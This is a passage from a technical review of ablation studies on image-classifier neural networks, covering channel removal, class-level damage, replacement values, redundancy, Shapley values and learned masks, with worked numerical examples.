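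Morcos and colleagues also ran cumulative removals, but to study memorisation. They trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Then they switched off more and more channels in random order and tracked accuracy on the training images, which all the networks had learned almost perfectly. Accuracy fell faster in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels. There was a smaller difference among networks trained on correct labels. Of 200 trained on CIFAR-10, the five most accurate on new images withstood removals better than the five least accurate. They suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a randomly chosen channel is more likely to be important for accuracy. If so, the number of channels a network can lose before its accuracy drops depends on how it learned the task as well as on its size.

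### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues responded within months in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They agreed that removing one channel barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy for each class. In one network, an AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, they removed a channel in the last convolutional layer that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and on "bedroom" by 15.

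Every class has the same number of test images, so the overall loss is the plain average of the class losses:

$$D_j = \frac{1}{365} \sum_{c=1}^{365} d_{j,c}$$

The loss on youth hostels lowers average accuracy by $23/365 = 0.063$ points, and the loss on bedrooms lowers it by $15/365 = 0.041$. Together they account for about half of the 0.2-point fall. There are 200 test images per class, so the two losses amount to 76 images out of 73,000. If removing a channel took one class from perfect accuracy to zero and had no other effect, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.27 points.

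Gains in other classes can further hide the damage from removing a channel. Zhou and colleagues saw slight improvements in classes unrelated to the removed channel. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found a larger improvement in a digit classifier with only 30 hidden units. Removing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. Removing another lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, so the finding that single removals hardly affect overall accuracy applies only to wider networks.

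Removing other channels in that layer also hurt individual classes. For more than half of the channels, removal lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points, while no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. But with 365 classes, chance alone would produce some sizable drops. Suppose a removal turned 5% of each class's images from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, by chance. With 200 images per class, a class's accuracy would typically shift by about 2 points, and the largest drop would be 6 or 7. Drops of 23 or 50 points are far outside this range, but a drop of 10 points is weaker evidence of a real effect.

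When a channel is removed, the class that loses the most accuracy may stand out partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues ran a control that accounts for much of this effect. They treated the values of a layer's channels as coordinates, rotated the axes at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. This removes a random mixture of channels, and the worst class is picked in the same way. The worst class lost less accuracy than when real channels were removed, which suggests that information about particular classes is concentrated in individual channels. The degree of concentration depends on training. Batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random channels during training, both reduced the worst class losses.

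They also removed channels greedily, each time choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five channels lowered accuracy on the class by about 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing random channels made almost no difference. A greedy search favours channels whose removal happens to do the most damage on the images used for choosing, so the figures may be somewhat too high if the same images were also used for testing.

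In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) avoided this by ranking channels on training images and measuring the damage from removing them on other images. They used a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they measured how accurately the network distinguished it from the rest, on a balanced set where guessing gives 50%.

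| Channels removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four channels lowered ski-resort accuracy to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 channels for each class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average. So, without any retraining, 20 of the 512 channels were necessary and nearly sufficient for the class, though the same 20 seem almost dispensable for overall accuracy.

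Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a channel's selectivity is a poor guide to the overall loss from removing it, but found that removing more selective channels tended to do more harm to the worst-hit class. They then trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the channel's selectivity for each of the 365 classes. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right for 38% of the channels, far more than guessing would achieve.

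High selectivity does not make a channel a detector either. Suppose a channel reaches an activation of 10 on 10% of the images of one class and on 1% of the images of each of the 999 other classes, and is zero on all other images. Its class averages are 1.0 and 0.1, so its selectivity is 0.82. Yet it stays at zero on 90% of the images of that class, and about 99% of the images that activate it belong to other classes. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that the most selective channels in real networks failed to respond to many images of their class, responded to many from other classes, or both.

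### Changing selectivity during training

Removing channels from a finished network cannot show whether the network had to learn selective channels in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, add that single removals also overlook channels with duplicates. (Removing channels in groups is one answer to this, and Shapley values, which average a channel's effect over many combinations, are another.) They therefore changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the loss:

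$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \cdot \text{mean selectivity}$$

The mean covers every convolutional layer. Training lowers the loss, so a negative $\alpha$ pushes selectivity down and a positive one pushes it up. They trained 20 networks for each setting. Lowering selectivity did little harm and sometimes helped:

| Network and images | Reduction in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
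|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold (0.35 to 0.22) | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold (0.35 to 0.12) | None detectable |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | About −2 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | −0.5 points |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 10-fold | About −1 point |

Raising selectivity in the ResNet18 lowered accuracy significantly even at the weakest setting, and the strongest setting reduced it from about 52% to about 25%.

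Training with the penalty reduced selectivity rather than just spreading it over combinations of channels. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching each layer for the most selective weighted sums of channels. These sums also became less selective as the penalty grew.

These results show that such networks don't need highly selective channels to classify well, at least on these image collections. They leave open what a selective channel does in a network that has learned one. A network trained under the penalty has different channels, so its success is no better evidence about the bed channel in AlexNet than a pruned network trained from scratch is about the original. The bed channel can be necessary for recognising bedrooms in AlexNet even if another network does without one. The results also rely on overall accuracy, the same measure that hid the damage to bedroom recognition.

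Even if a trained network doesn't need its selective channels, those in the early and middle layers may be left over from a stage of training when it did. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked selectivity in a ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch, then fell over the next few in all but the last of the network's four blocks of layers. Suppressing it in the first three blocks from the start of training caused a lasting drop in accuracy, but suppressing it from the second epoch onwards made little difference.

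In the finished network, the effect of removing the most selective channels first depended on depth. It did less harm than removing channels at random in the first three blocks, but more harm in the last block.

### What takes the channel's place

"Switching off" a channel sounds like a single operation, but the next layer has to receive some number. Most of the studies above used zero. The alternatives include the channel's mean over many images and its activation on a different image. The choice decides which images the removal affects. Take a simple channel that outputs 10 on 10% of the images and 0 on the rest, so that its mean is 1:

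| Replacement | Images on which the output changes | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 10 |
| The mean | 100% | 9 |
| The value on another image, chosen at random | 18% | 18 |

If this channel detects beds, an output of zero signals to later layers that there is no bed. Setting the channel to zero therefore makes the network process a bedroom as a room without a bed, and has no effect on pictures without beds. This helps to explain why Zhou and colleagues found large accuracy losses for individual classes but tiny losses overall. Setting the channel to its mean would instead add a weak bed signal to the nine in ten pictures that have no bed.

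When Morcos and colleagues removed channels cumulatively on CIFAR-10, replacing them with their mean did significantly more harm than replacing them with zero, even though the mean produces the smallest average squared change. A possible reason is that the mean may be a value the channel never takes, so replacing many channels this way would give the next layer faint traces of many patterns at once. Amjad and colleagues found the mean slightly less damaging in a few of their networks. No replacement is neutral for every channel, and the mean is safer for the nearly constant units that Mozer and Smolensky described.

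An activation from another image is a value the channel does produce, but on average it is further from the right value than the mean is. If a channel's activations have variance $\sigma^2$, replacing them with the mean gives an average squared change of $\sigma^2$. Replacing them with an independent draw gives $2\sigma^2$, which makes the typical change $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, saw the effect when they removed whole blocks, rather than channels, from an image classifier. Activations from other images did more harm than the mean in seven of the 12 blocks and less in none.

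Their main experiment measured how much of the harm from removing a block comes from the size of the disturbance and how much from losing what the block computed. For every removal, they made a second change of exactly the same size at the same place, but shuffled it across channels so that it no longer matched the block's output. In the smallest version of the classifier, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 points on average, and the shuffled changes did almost exactly as much harm. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled change did, so the comparison can detect lost content. A large loss of accuracy may therefore show only that the network is fragile at that point. Among the channel studies, the random rotations of Zhou and colleagues come closest to this control. A rotation preserves a layer's total squared activation,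 so the random removals match the real ones in size on average, but not individually.

### Zero before batch normalisation

Zeroing a channel can mean zeroing its filter's weights and bias or zeroing its feature map after ReLU. The two have the same effect only if nothing in between adds a constant. Batch normalisation adds one when it subtracts the channel mean stored from training and adds a learned shift.

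Take a channel with a mean of −2, a standard deviation of 1, a scale of 1 and a shift of 0.5. If its weights and bias are all zero, the convolution outputs 0 everywhere, and normalisation turns this into

$$1 \cdot \frac{0 - (-2)}{1} + 0.5 = 2.5$$

ReLU passes 2.5 on unchanged, so the channel that was supposed to be off now sends 2.5 from every position of every image. Before the change, its normalised values had an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so it is now fixed two standard deviations above its usual average. If the mean had been +2 instead of −2, the result would have been −1.5, which ReLU would have turned into the intended zero. The same procedure therefore turns some channels off and holds others at a positive constant, depending on statistics that have nothing to do with their importance.

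Meyes and colleagues zeroed the weights and biases of filters in a VGG-19 with batch normalisation and described this as eliminating the filters' activation. That is correct only if they also zeroed batch normalisation's shift and stored mean, or set the feature map to zero later. Zhou and colleagues also removed channels by zeroing weights and bias. This works in the plain AlexNet with the bed channel, but the same doubt applies to their networks with batch normalisation. The channel masks of Molchanov and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying the map by zero after ReLU.

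### The least harmful constant

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a network's performance. The replacement deletes the information that the component passed to the rest of the network about the current input. It can also insert false information, which the paper calls spoofing. The network may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed.

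Their proposal is to use the constant that does the least harm:

$$a_j^{*} = \arg\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, \mathcal{L}\big(f_{A_j = a}(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output of the full network, $f_{A_j=a}(x)$ is the output with component $j$ fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two outputs are. In practice, $a$ starts at the mean and is improved by gradient descent.

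No replacement that ignores the current input can do less harm than the best constant. Zero and the mean are themselves constants. A random activation from another image is a different constant each time, so its expected harm is an average over constants and cannot be lower than the harm from the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any harm beyond this minimum to spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2, a language model, not on an image classifier. For the median component, replacing the activation with the best constant did 11.1% as much harm as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using a random activation. By this account, most of the harm measured with the usual methods came from spoofing. The components' order of importance also changed. They compared each method's ranking with the one they got by replacing activations with those for a matched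 sentence that lacked the relevant information. The correlation was 0.590 for zero, 0.825 for the mean and 0.907 for the best constant.

The best constant depends on the images used to find it, which matters when studying a single class. If all the images are bedrooms, the best constant for the bed channel is probably a typical "bed" value. The network would still recognise bedrooms, so the channel would look unnecessary. Finding the constant on images of all classes avoids this.

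An easier safeguard is to repeat the experiment with a different replacement for the channel's output. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and repeats its main experiments with the mean. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three replacements and finds with each one that removing the neurons linked to a task hurts performance on that task more than removing neurons linked to other tasks.

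### Unnatural combinations

If different replacement values give similar results, that is reassuring but not conclusive, because all of them can create combinations of activations that no real image produces. Suppose one channel responds to beds and another to pillows, and in real images both are on or both are off. Replacing the bed channel's value with one from another image can leave the bed channel on and the pillow channel off, even though each value is ordinary on its own.

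Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural activations of two channels fill a disc of radius $r$, then the points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$, measured from the centre, both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The same can happen with any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where every combination of values is natural.

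Pushing activations outside their natural range does not undermine a conclusion about the output if the difference has no effect on later layers. But it can activate a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, and the experiment then measures the effect of that pathway. Grant and colleagues call these cases "pernicious".

Checking how natural the altered activations look may not reveal the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in language models so they would know which interventions worked through them. They then scored each successful intervention by its distance from natural activations. On one of their two tasks, when an intervention that used a hidden pathway was compared with one that didn't, two common distance measures rated the first as farther from natural in only 21% to 46% of cases, depending on the model and the type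 of pathway. Chance would be 50%, so the interventions that used hidden pathways tended to look more natural.

A test that forced later layers' activations back into their normal range did much better when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside that range. It was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity, but this figure excludes any pathways the test misses.

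## Redundancy and the removal of channels in groups

Testing channels by removing them one at a time can miss a channel that matters, because another may provide the same information. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into two equally common classes and relies on two identical channels to tell them apart. It classifies 90% of the pictures correctly with either channel or both, but only 50%, the same as guessing, with neither. Removing either channel alone doesn't change accuracy, so a researcher who tests every channel separately will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points.

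Single removals can also exaggerate. If the network needs both channels together, accuracy falls to 50% when either is missing. Each removal then costs the full 40 points, and so does removing both. The single costs add up to the joint cost only if each channel makes its own separate contribution:

| How the two channels work | Accuracy with neither, one, both | Cost of removing one | Two single costs added up | Cost of removing both |
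|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 50%, 90%, 90% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The network needs both | 50%, 50%, 90% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Each adds its own share | 50%, 70%, 90% | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The same two channels can follow either of the first two patterns. Say each adds 5 to the score of the right class. If that class needs 3 from the pair to win, either channel is enough, but if it needs 8, the network needs both. The amount required varies from image to image, so two channels may be backups for each other on easy images and jointly necessary on hard ones.

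If $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the costs of the single removals and $D_{12}$ is the cost of removing both, the interaction between the channels is

$$I_{12} = D_{12} - D_1 - D_2$$

This gives 40 for the backups, −40 for the pair that the network needs together and 0 for the independent pair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity for language models, measured on the model's outputs instead of its accuracy. It proves that a completely dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a unit that does nothing, so no score built from those three measurements can distinguish them.

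### Single removals as predictions of group removals

These errors do not always cancel out, even in a network with thousands of channels. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and switched off a random 5% of its 22,720 convolutional filters at once, about 1,136. They recorded each image's margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any wrong class) and tried to predict it by adding up the effects of single removals. The predictions had an average correlation of only 0.34 with the actual margins.

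They did better by fitting the scores to group removals from the start. For each image, they ran 100,000 random group removals and used linear regression to find one score $w_i$ per filter, so that the margin with only the filters in $S$ switched on is roughly

$$g(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

On new random groups, the correlation rose to 0.65. The backup example suggests one reason. If 5% of channels are missing at random, a channel's backup is missing 5% of the time, and removing the channel causes a 40-point drop only in those cases. Its fitted score is therefore about 2, while its single-removal score is 0.

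A correlation of 0.65 means that the fitted scores account for about 42% of the variation in the margin. Interactions probably explain part of the rest, and errors in fitting 22,720 scores to a limited sample may also contribute. Shah and colleagues also zeroed the filters' weights, which does not reliably switch a channel off when batch normalisation follows.

Even so, the scores were good enough to find small groups of filters with large effects. Switching off eight filters, chosen because they mattered more for pictures of chain-link fences than for others, lowered accuracy on that class from 66% to 20% and left overall accuracy about the same.

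Parts of a network with small individual effects can also matter as a group. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that the largest weights dominate when tested individually, but that smaller weights contribute more and more collectively. But in large networks, removing a single weight changes accuracy by little more than noise, so rankings of individual weights are unreliable.

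### Prunable and redundant channels

A channel can be spare in two ways. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, call a unit *prunable* if removing it hardly changes the network's output, and *redundant* if its activity is a weighted sum of the activities of other units in its layer. They construct examples showing that a unit can have either property without the other.

A small version of their argument starts with a network whose last hidden layer has one channel, with activity $u$ and an outgoing weight of 2. The output is $2u$. Each of these wider networks gives the same output with two channels:

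| Activities | Outgoing weights | Output without the second channel | The second channel is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ and $u$ | 2 and 0 | $2u$ | Prunable and redundant |
| $u$ and an unrelated $v$ | 2 and 0 | $2u$ | Prunable only |
| $u$ and $u$ | 51 and −49 | $51u$ | Redundant only |

If the original weight is $\theta$, the weights in the last row are $\frac{1}{2}(\theta + b)$ and $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - b)$ for some large $b$, here 100. They add up to $\theta$, so the duplicates together do exactly what the single channel did. Removing one leaves a large weight with nothing to offset it.

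An engineer could delete the second channel in the last row without any loss by changing the first channel's weight from 51 to 2. A redundant channel is dispensable only if other weights change to make up for it, and fine-tuning can make that change. This is one way a channel can be essential to the original network and still have a 0 in the mask of a retrained one. The channel with activity $v$ in the middle row can mislead in a different way, because it may respond strongly to something recognisable even though the next layer gives it no weight.

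Casper and colleagues add that channels that can be pruned individually can't necessarily be pruned as a group. In the backup example, either channel can be pruned, but not both.

### How spare units grow with width

Casper and colleagues trained networks at a quarter, half, one, two and four times the usual width to see what wider networks do with their extra units. They measured prunability by how many random units they could switch off before 20% of the predicted labels changed. They tried three random draws and kept the best result.

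Redundancy was measured with principal component analysis, which finds the smallest number of weighted sums of channels that can reproduce a layer's activity to a chosen accuracy. If a layer has 100 channels and 30 such sums reproduce 95% of the variance, 70 channels count as redundant.

The two measurements are less comparable than they seem because they use different units in convolutional layers. The test for prunability treats every position of every feature map as a separate unit, so it removes random positions within the maps rather than whole channels. The test for redundancy treats each channel as one unit, but it can miss a channel that responds only to a rare pattern. Such a channel may vary so little overall that it falls within the ignored 5%, even if no other channel in the layer resembles it.

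The gain $g$ is the average factor by which the number of prunable or redundant units increases when the width doubles. A gain of 2 means that these units' share of the network stays the same, as expected for untrained networks. Any excess over 2 therefore comes from training.

When Casper and colleagues widened ResNet18 and Inception-v3, both trained on ImageNet, the number of prunable units grew much faster than the network, while the number of redundant channels grew at about the same rate as the network. The two widest versions of Inception-v3 did not fit on their hardware, so they widened one layer instead, and spare units increased only in that layer. In AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10, the numbers of prunable units and redundant channels both more than doubled with each doubling of width.

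Even when the gain is above 2, most of the units added by doubling the width may not be prunable. For example, if 20 of 100 units are prunable and the gain is 2.5, doubling the width gives 50 prunable units out of 200, so the network has gained 30 prunable units and 70 others. In every network tested, the number of units that were not prunable or not redundant also rose with width, though it less than doubled.

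The kind of spare unit a network developed depended on its random initial weights. Casper and colleagues compared three common initialization schemes, Glorot, He and LeCun, which differ in the variance of those weights. In the AlexNets, schemes that led to more prunable units led to fewer redundant ones. Accuracy did not fall as the networks got wider under any of the schemes, so it can't be used to tell which kind of spare unit a network has.

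AlexNets that had memorised randomly labelled pictures also more than doubled their number of redundant channels each time their width doubled, so redundant channels are not a sign of useful learning.

### Interchangeable groups in the last layer

If most of a layer is redundant, one random group of its channels should work about as well as another. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) tested this by keeping a random group of channels in the last hidden layer and zeroing the rest, without retraining. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, about 100 of the layer's 512 channels were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. For CIFAR-100, it took about 200 of 1,024 channels.

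A weighted sum of the channels in such a group could also reproduce the whole layer's activity almost perfectly. The remaining error looked like independent noise, so the layer behaved like several noisy copies of the same information. This may explain why wider networks are more accurate, since averaging over more copies reduces the noise. Making the layer four times as wide roughly halved the gap between the network's error and that of a large ensemble of networks.

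The copies appeared only when training penalised large weights and continued until the network made no errors on the training images. Doimo and colleagues found no copies in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, even after widening the last layer to 8,192 channels. That network misclassified about 8% of its training images, and half the layer could not reproduce the other half. Results about spare channels on CIFAR-10 may therefore not apply to ImageNet.

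Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) report a result in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* that seems at first to contradict this. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, kept a random 20% of the units in its second-to-last layer and trained a new output layer on them to classify CIFAR-10. Accuracy was within 5% of the full layer's, and different random subsets did about equally well.

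But CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and the new output layer could adapt to whichever units were left. Nanda and colleagues could discard fewer units on harder tasks. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, they could discard 90% of the units for CIFAR-10, 50% for CIFAR-100 and 20% for a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. Whether a unit is spare therefore depends on the task and on how freely the rest of the network can adjust. They also warn that discarding units can widen the gaps in accuracy between classes.

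### Rebuilding a channel from its neighbours

Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026), in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, look for backups of individual channels. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-100 and asked two questions about each channel: how much it tells about the classifier's margin, and how much it overlaps with other channels in its layer. Both measures use the correlation $\rho$ between two quantities, converted to

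$$-\frac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$$

Relevance measures how a channel's average activation relates to the margin. Overlap measures how the channel's activations relate to those of another channel, averaged over all the other channels in the layer. The correlation between overlap and a close stand-in for relevance was about 0.05, so a channel that predicts the right answer well is about as likely as any other to have substitutes.

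They then removed 2,720 channels, one at a time, from the frozen networks. Where a removal did more than trivial damage, they also tried replacing the missing channel with a prediction made from eight other channels in the same layer. This helped in 84.3% of cases and typically undid 68.7% of the damage. Most of these channels thus resemble the last row of the table of constructions, because removing one damages the network even though other channels in its layer contain much of the missing information.

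Some of the recovery may come from restoring the channel's usual average. But recovery correlated more strongly with how well the neighbours predicted the channel (rank correlation 0.423) than with relevance to the task (0.225). In early layers, one near-duplicate could often replace a channel, while in later layers it took a larger group.

Knowing about overlap also helped with pruning, though not always. When Safaai and colleagues pruned the networks to the same amount of computation, the best score based on a channel's input and its overlap with neighbours gave accuracy 6.6 to 10.1 points higher than the best score based on relevance, averaged over a range of pruning levels. In VGG-16, however, pruning by the size of the filter's weights worked better than either. Safaai and colleagues looked for substitutes mainly within the same layer, so they could have missed substitutes in later layers.

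### Sharing credit with the Shapley value

The *Shapley value*, used in game theory to divide a reward fairly among players, gives each channel one number while still taking groups into account. Every channel starts switched off, and the channels are switched on one at a time in random order. A channel's Shapley value is the change in accuracy when it is switched on, averaged over all possible orders.

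Two backup channels can be added in only two orders. Whichever channel comes first raises accuracy from 50% to 90% and gets credit for 40 points, and the other gets none. Each channel comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a Shapley value of 20 points, whereas single removals gave both zero.

For $n$ channels, if $V(S)$ is the accuracy with only the group $S$ switched on, the Shapley value of channel $i$ is

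$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum runs over all groups that lack channel $i$. Dividing each term by the number of groups of the same size gives every size the same total weight.

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied the Shapley value to image classifiers. They chose it because it is the only way of dividing a network's performance among its channels that meets three conditions. A channel that never changes performance gets zero. Two channels that have the same effect when added to any group of other channels get equal values. If performance is the sum of two measures, a channel's value is the sum of its values on each.

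Their main network, an Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet, has 17,216 filters. The number of possible groups has 5,183 digits, so they estimated the values by sampling:

1. Put the filters in random order and remove them one at a time from the full network, recording each change in accuracy.
2. Stop when accuracy falls below a threshold, and count the contributions of all the filters still in place as zero.
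3. Update each filter's average contribution, along with a range that probably contains the true value.
4. In the next order, measure only filters whose range includes the current 100th-highest value, since it is still unclear whether they belong in the top 100. Finish when there are none left.

Stopping early saves a lot of computation because removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break Inception-v3. Focusing on the unclear cases cut the number of samples by a further factor of about 11 in a smaller network. The calculation for Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

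Ghorbani and Zou did not retrain the network. They replaced a removed filter's output with its mean over a set of images, which keeps the average signal to the next layer unchanged.

### Twenty filters out of 17,216

Most filters had Shapley values close to zero, and a few had large ones. Removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

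This shows that the ranking identifies filters the network depends on heavily, but the comparison with random removal is weak. The top filters were more often in early layers, where removing even one filter tends to do more harm, while a random choice from the whole network mostly picks filters from the wide later layers. As with pruning scores, a fairer control would remove as many random filters from each layer as the ranked removal did.

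Ghorbani and Zou also used Shapley values to rank filters by their contribution to a single class, leaving out the 20% that contributed most to overall accuracy. For the class "carousel", removing the top ten filters lowered accuracy to 20%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. When filters were ranked by neuron conductance, a gradient-based measure, accuracy fell to 64% and 40%. The test used 25 images of the class, so 20% is five images and 8% is two. For all four classes they illustrate, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also did more damage than removing those ranked highest by the effect of removing each one alone.

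Training can reduce a network's dependence on a few filters but not eliminate it. Ghorbani and Zou trained a smaller network, SqueezeNet, to classify faces as male or female, once normally and once with random filters switched off. The second version had more filters with values near zero and could lose almost half of its lowest-ranked filters, but removing its top 30 still ruined its performance.

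### Repairing a face classifier

Some filters have negative Shapley values, so on average they make performance worse. Ghorbani and Zou used this to repair the SqueezeNet face classifier. It was 98% accurate on CelebA, the celebrity photographs it was trained on, but much less accurate on PPB, a collection with equal numbers of black women, black men, white women and white men. For black women its accuracy was only 54.7%.

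Researchers computed how much each filter contributed to accuracy on half of the PPB images, removed the filters with the most negative contributions, and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy for black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy over the whole collection rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on CelebA fell slightly.

The repair worked, but it does not show that the removed filters detected race. White women also benefited substantially, and PPB may differ from CelebA in other ways, such as lighting or pose. Removing filters that respond to those differences could also have raised accuracy.

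A filter's value also depends on what the researcher measures. In another experiment on Inception-v3, Ghorbani and Zou valued filters by how much they help an attacker fool the network with tiny changes to an image. The rank correlation between these values and the values for ordinary accuracy was only 0.3. Removing the top 16 filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the removal could still design a new attack.

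### Finding a channel's partners

A Shapley value does not show whether a channel has a backup, or which channel that backup is. In the pair that the network needs together, the first channel added contributes nothing and the second contributes 40, so each again gets 20. The independent channels also get 20 each. Removing one channel has a different effect in each of the three pairs, but the Shapley values are identical.

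Copies also lower each other's scores, because the value is divided among them. If any one of ten identical channels is enough for the 40 points, each gets a value of 4 and ranks below a lone channel that adds 5, although removing all ten would do far more harm than removing the lone channel.

The dilution can be much worse in a large, fragile network. Suppose a network stops working once a random 10% of its channels have been removed. A channel with no backup that adds 40 points whenever the rest of the network works gets credit in 10% of removal orders, so its value is 4. If the channel has one backup, it gets credit only when both are among the first 10% removed and the backup is removed first. That happens in 0.5% of orders, so its value is 0.2. A low Shapley value is therefore weak evidence that what a channel does is unimportant. Researchers still use the score to decide what to keep,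 as in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026), which ranks neurons when there is room to preserve only some.

A more direct way to find backups is to remove one channel and, while it is out, test the removal of each other channel again. The damage from removing a backup will then rise, from 0 to 40 in the example. Gong and colleagues used this method to recover known backup components in the language model GPT-2, and it did much better than scores from the intact model. The backups did not show up when they first removed other components whose removal did similar damage, so the method was not just detecting a weakened network. Testing for the partners of one chosen channel takes only one extra round of single removals.

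Finding all the partners in a network is much harder. Hadad and colleagues search for *blocking sets*, groups of channels whose removal breaks the behaviour whichever other channels stay. A sufficient set must include at least one member of every blocking set. In the backup example, the smallest blocking set is the pair, so a sufficient set needs only one of the two channels. In the joint-need example, each channel is a blocking set by itself, so a sufficient set must contain both. Blocking sets distinguish these two cases, which the Shapley value does not.

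The rule linking blocking sets to the smallest sufficient set holds only if adding parts never breaks the behaviour. The toy network doesn't meet this condition. Its first three parts form a sufficient set that fails if any one of them is removed, but still works if the second and third are removed together. The number of groups is another obstacle. Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three filters in small networks, but the 4,224 channels in VGG-16 form about 8.9 million pairs and 12.6 billion groups of three.

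None of these methods shows what a channel responds to. To find out, Ghorbani and Zou separately looked at the images that activated their top filters most strongly and generated artificial ones. One of the most important filters for "zebra" responded to diagonal stripes. For "dumbbell", one responded to dumbbell shapes and another to people with visible arms, probably because photographs of dumbbells often include someone lifting them.

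## Masks fitted to one class, one image or one feature

There are too many groups of channels to test them all, so researchers search for a good group with gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network's weights. They freeze the weights, put a gate on every part of the network and train only the gates to preserve a chosen behaviour. This lets them fit a separate mask to one class, one image or one hidden channel. Because the surviving weights are unchanged, such a mask is better evidence about the original network than a compression mask after retraining. But the masked network can still produce the behaviour by a route that the full network never used.

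### Training a gate that is either open or closed

Let $m_i$ be the gate on part $i$, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. The usual objective has two terms:

$$\min_{m} \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x; m),\, t(x)\big) + \alpha \sum_i m_i$$

Here $f(x; m)$ is the output of the masked network for image $x$, $t(x)$ is the target, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output is from the target. The target can be the correct label, the output of the full network or the activation of one channel. The second term adds $\alpha$ for every open gate. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, keeping a part reduces the total only if it lowers the loss by more than 0.01.

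Gradient descent relies on how the loss changes when a gate's value changes slightly, so it cannot directly train gates that must be 0 or 1. Intermediate values would solve this, but a gate of 0.5 halves a weight, so training the gates could alter the network's computation instead of selecting part of it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, keep the gates binary and train the probability that each one is open. Each gate has an adjustable number $l$, and its probability of being open is $\sigma(l) = 1/(1+e^{-l})$, which starts at 0.9.

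At each training step they draw two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 for each gate, and compute

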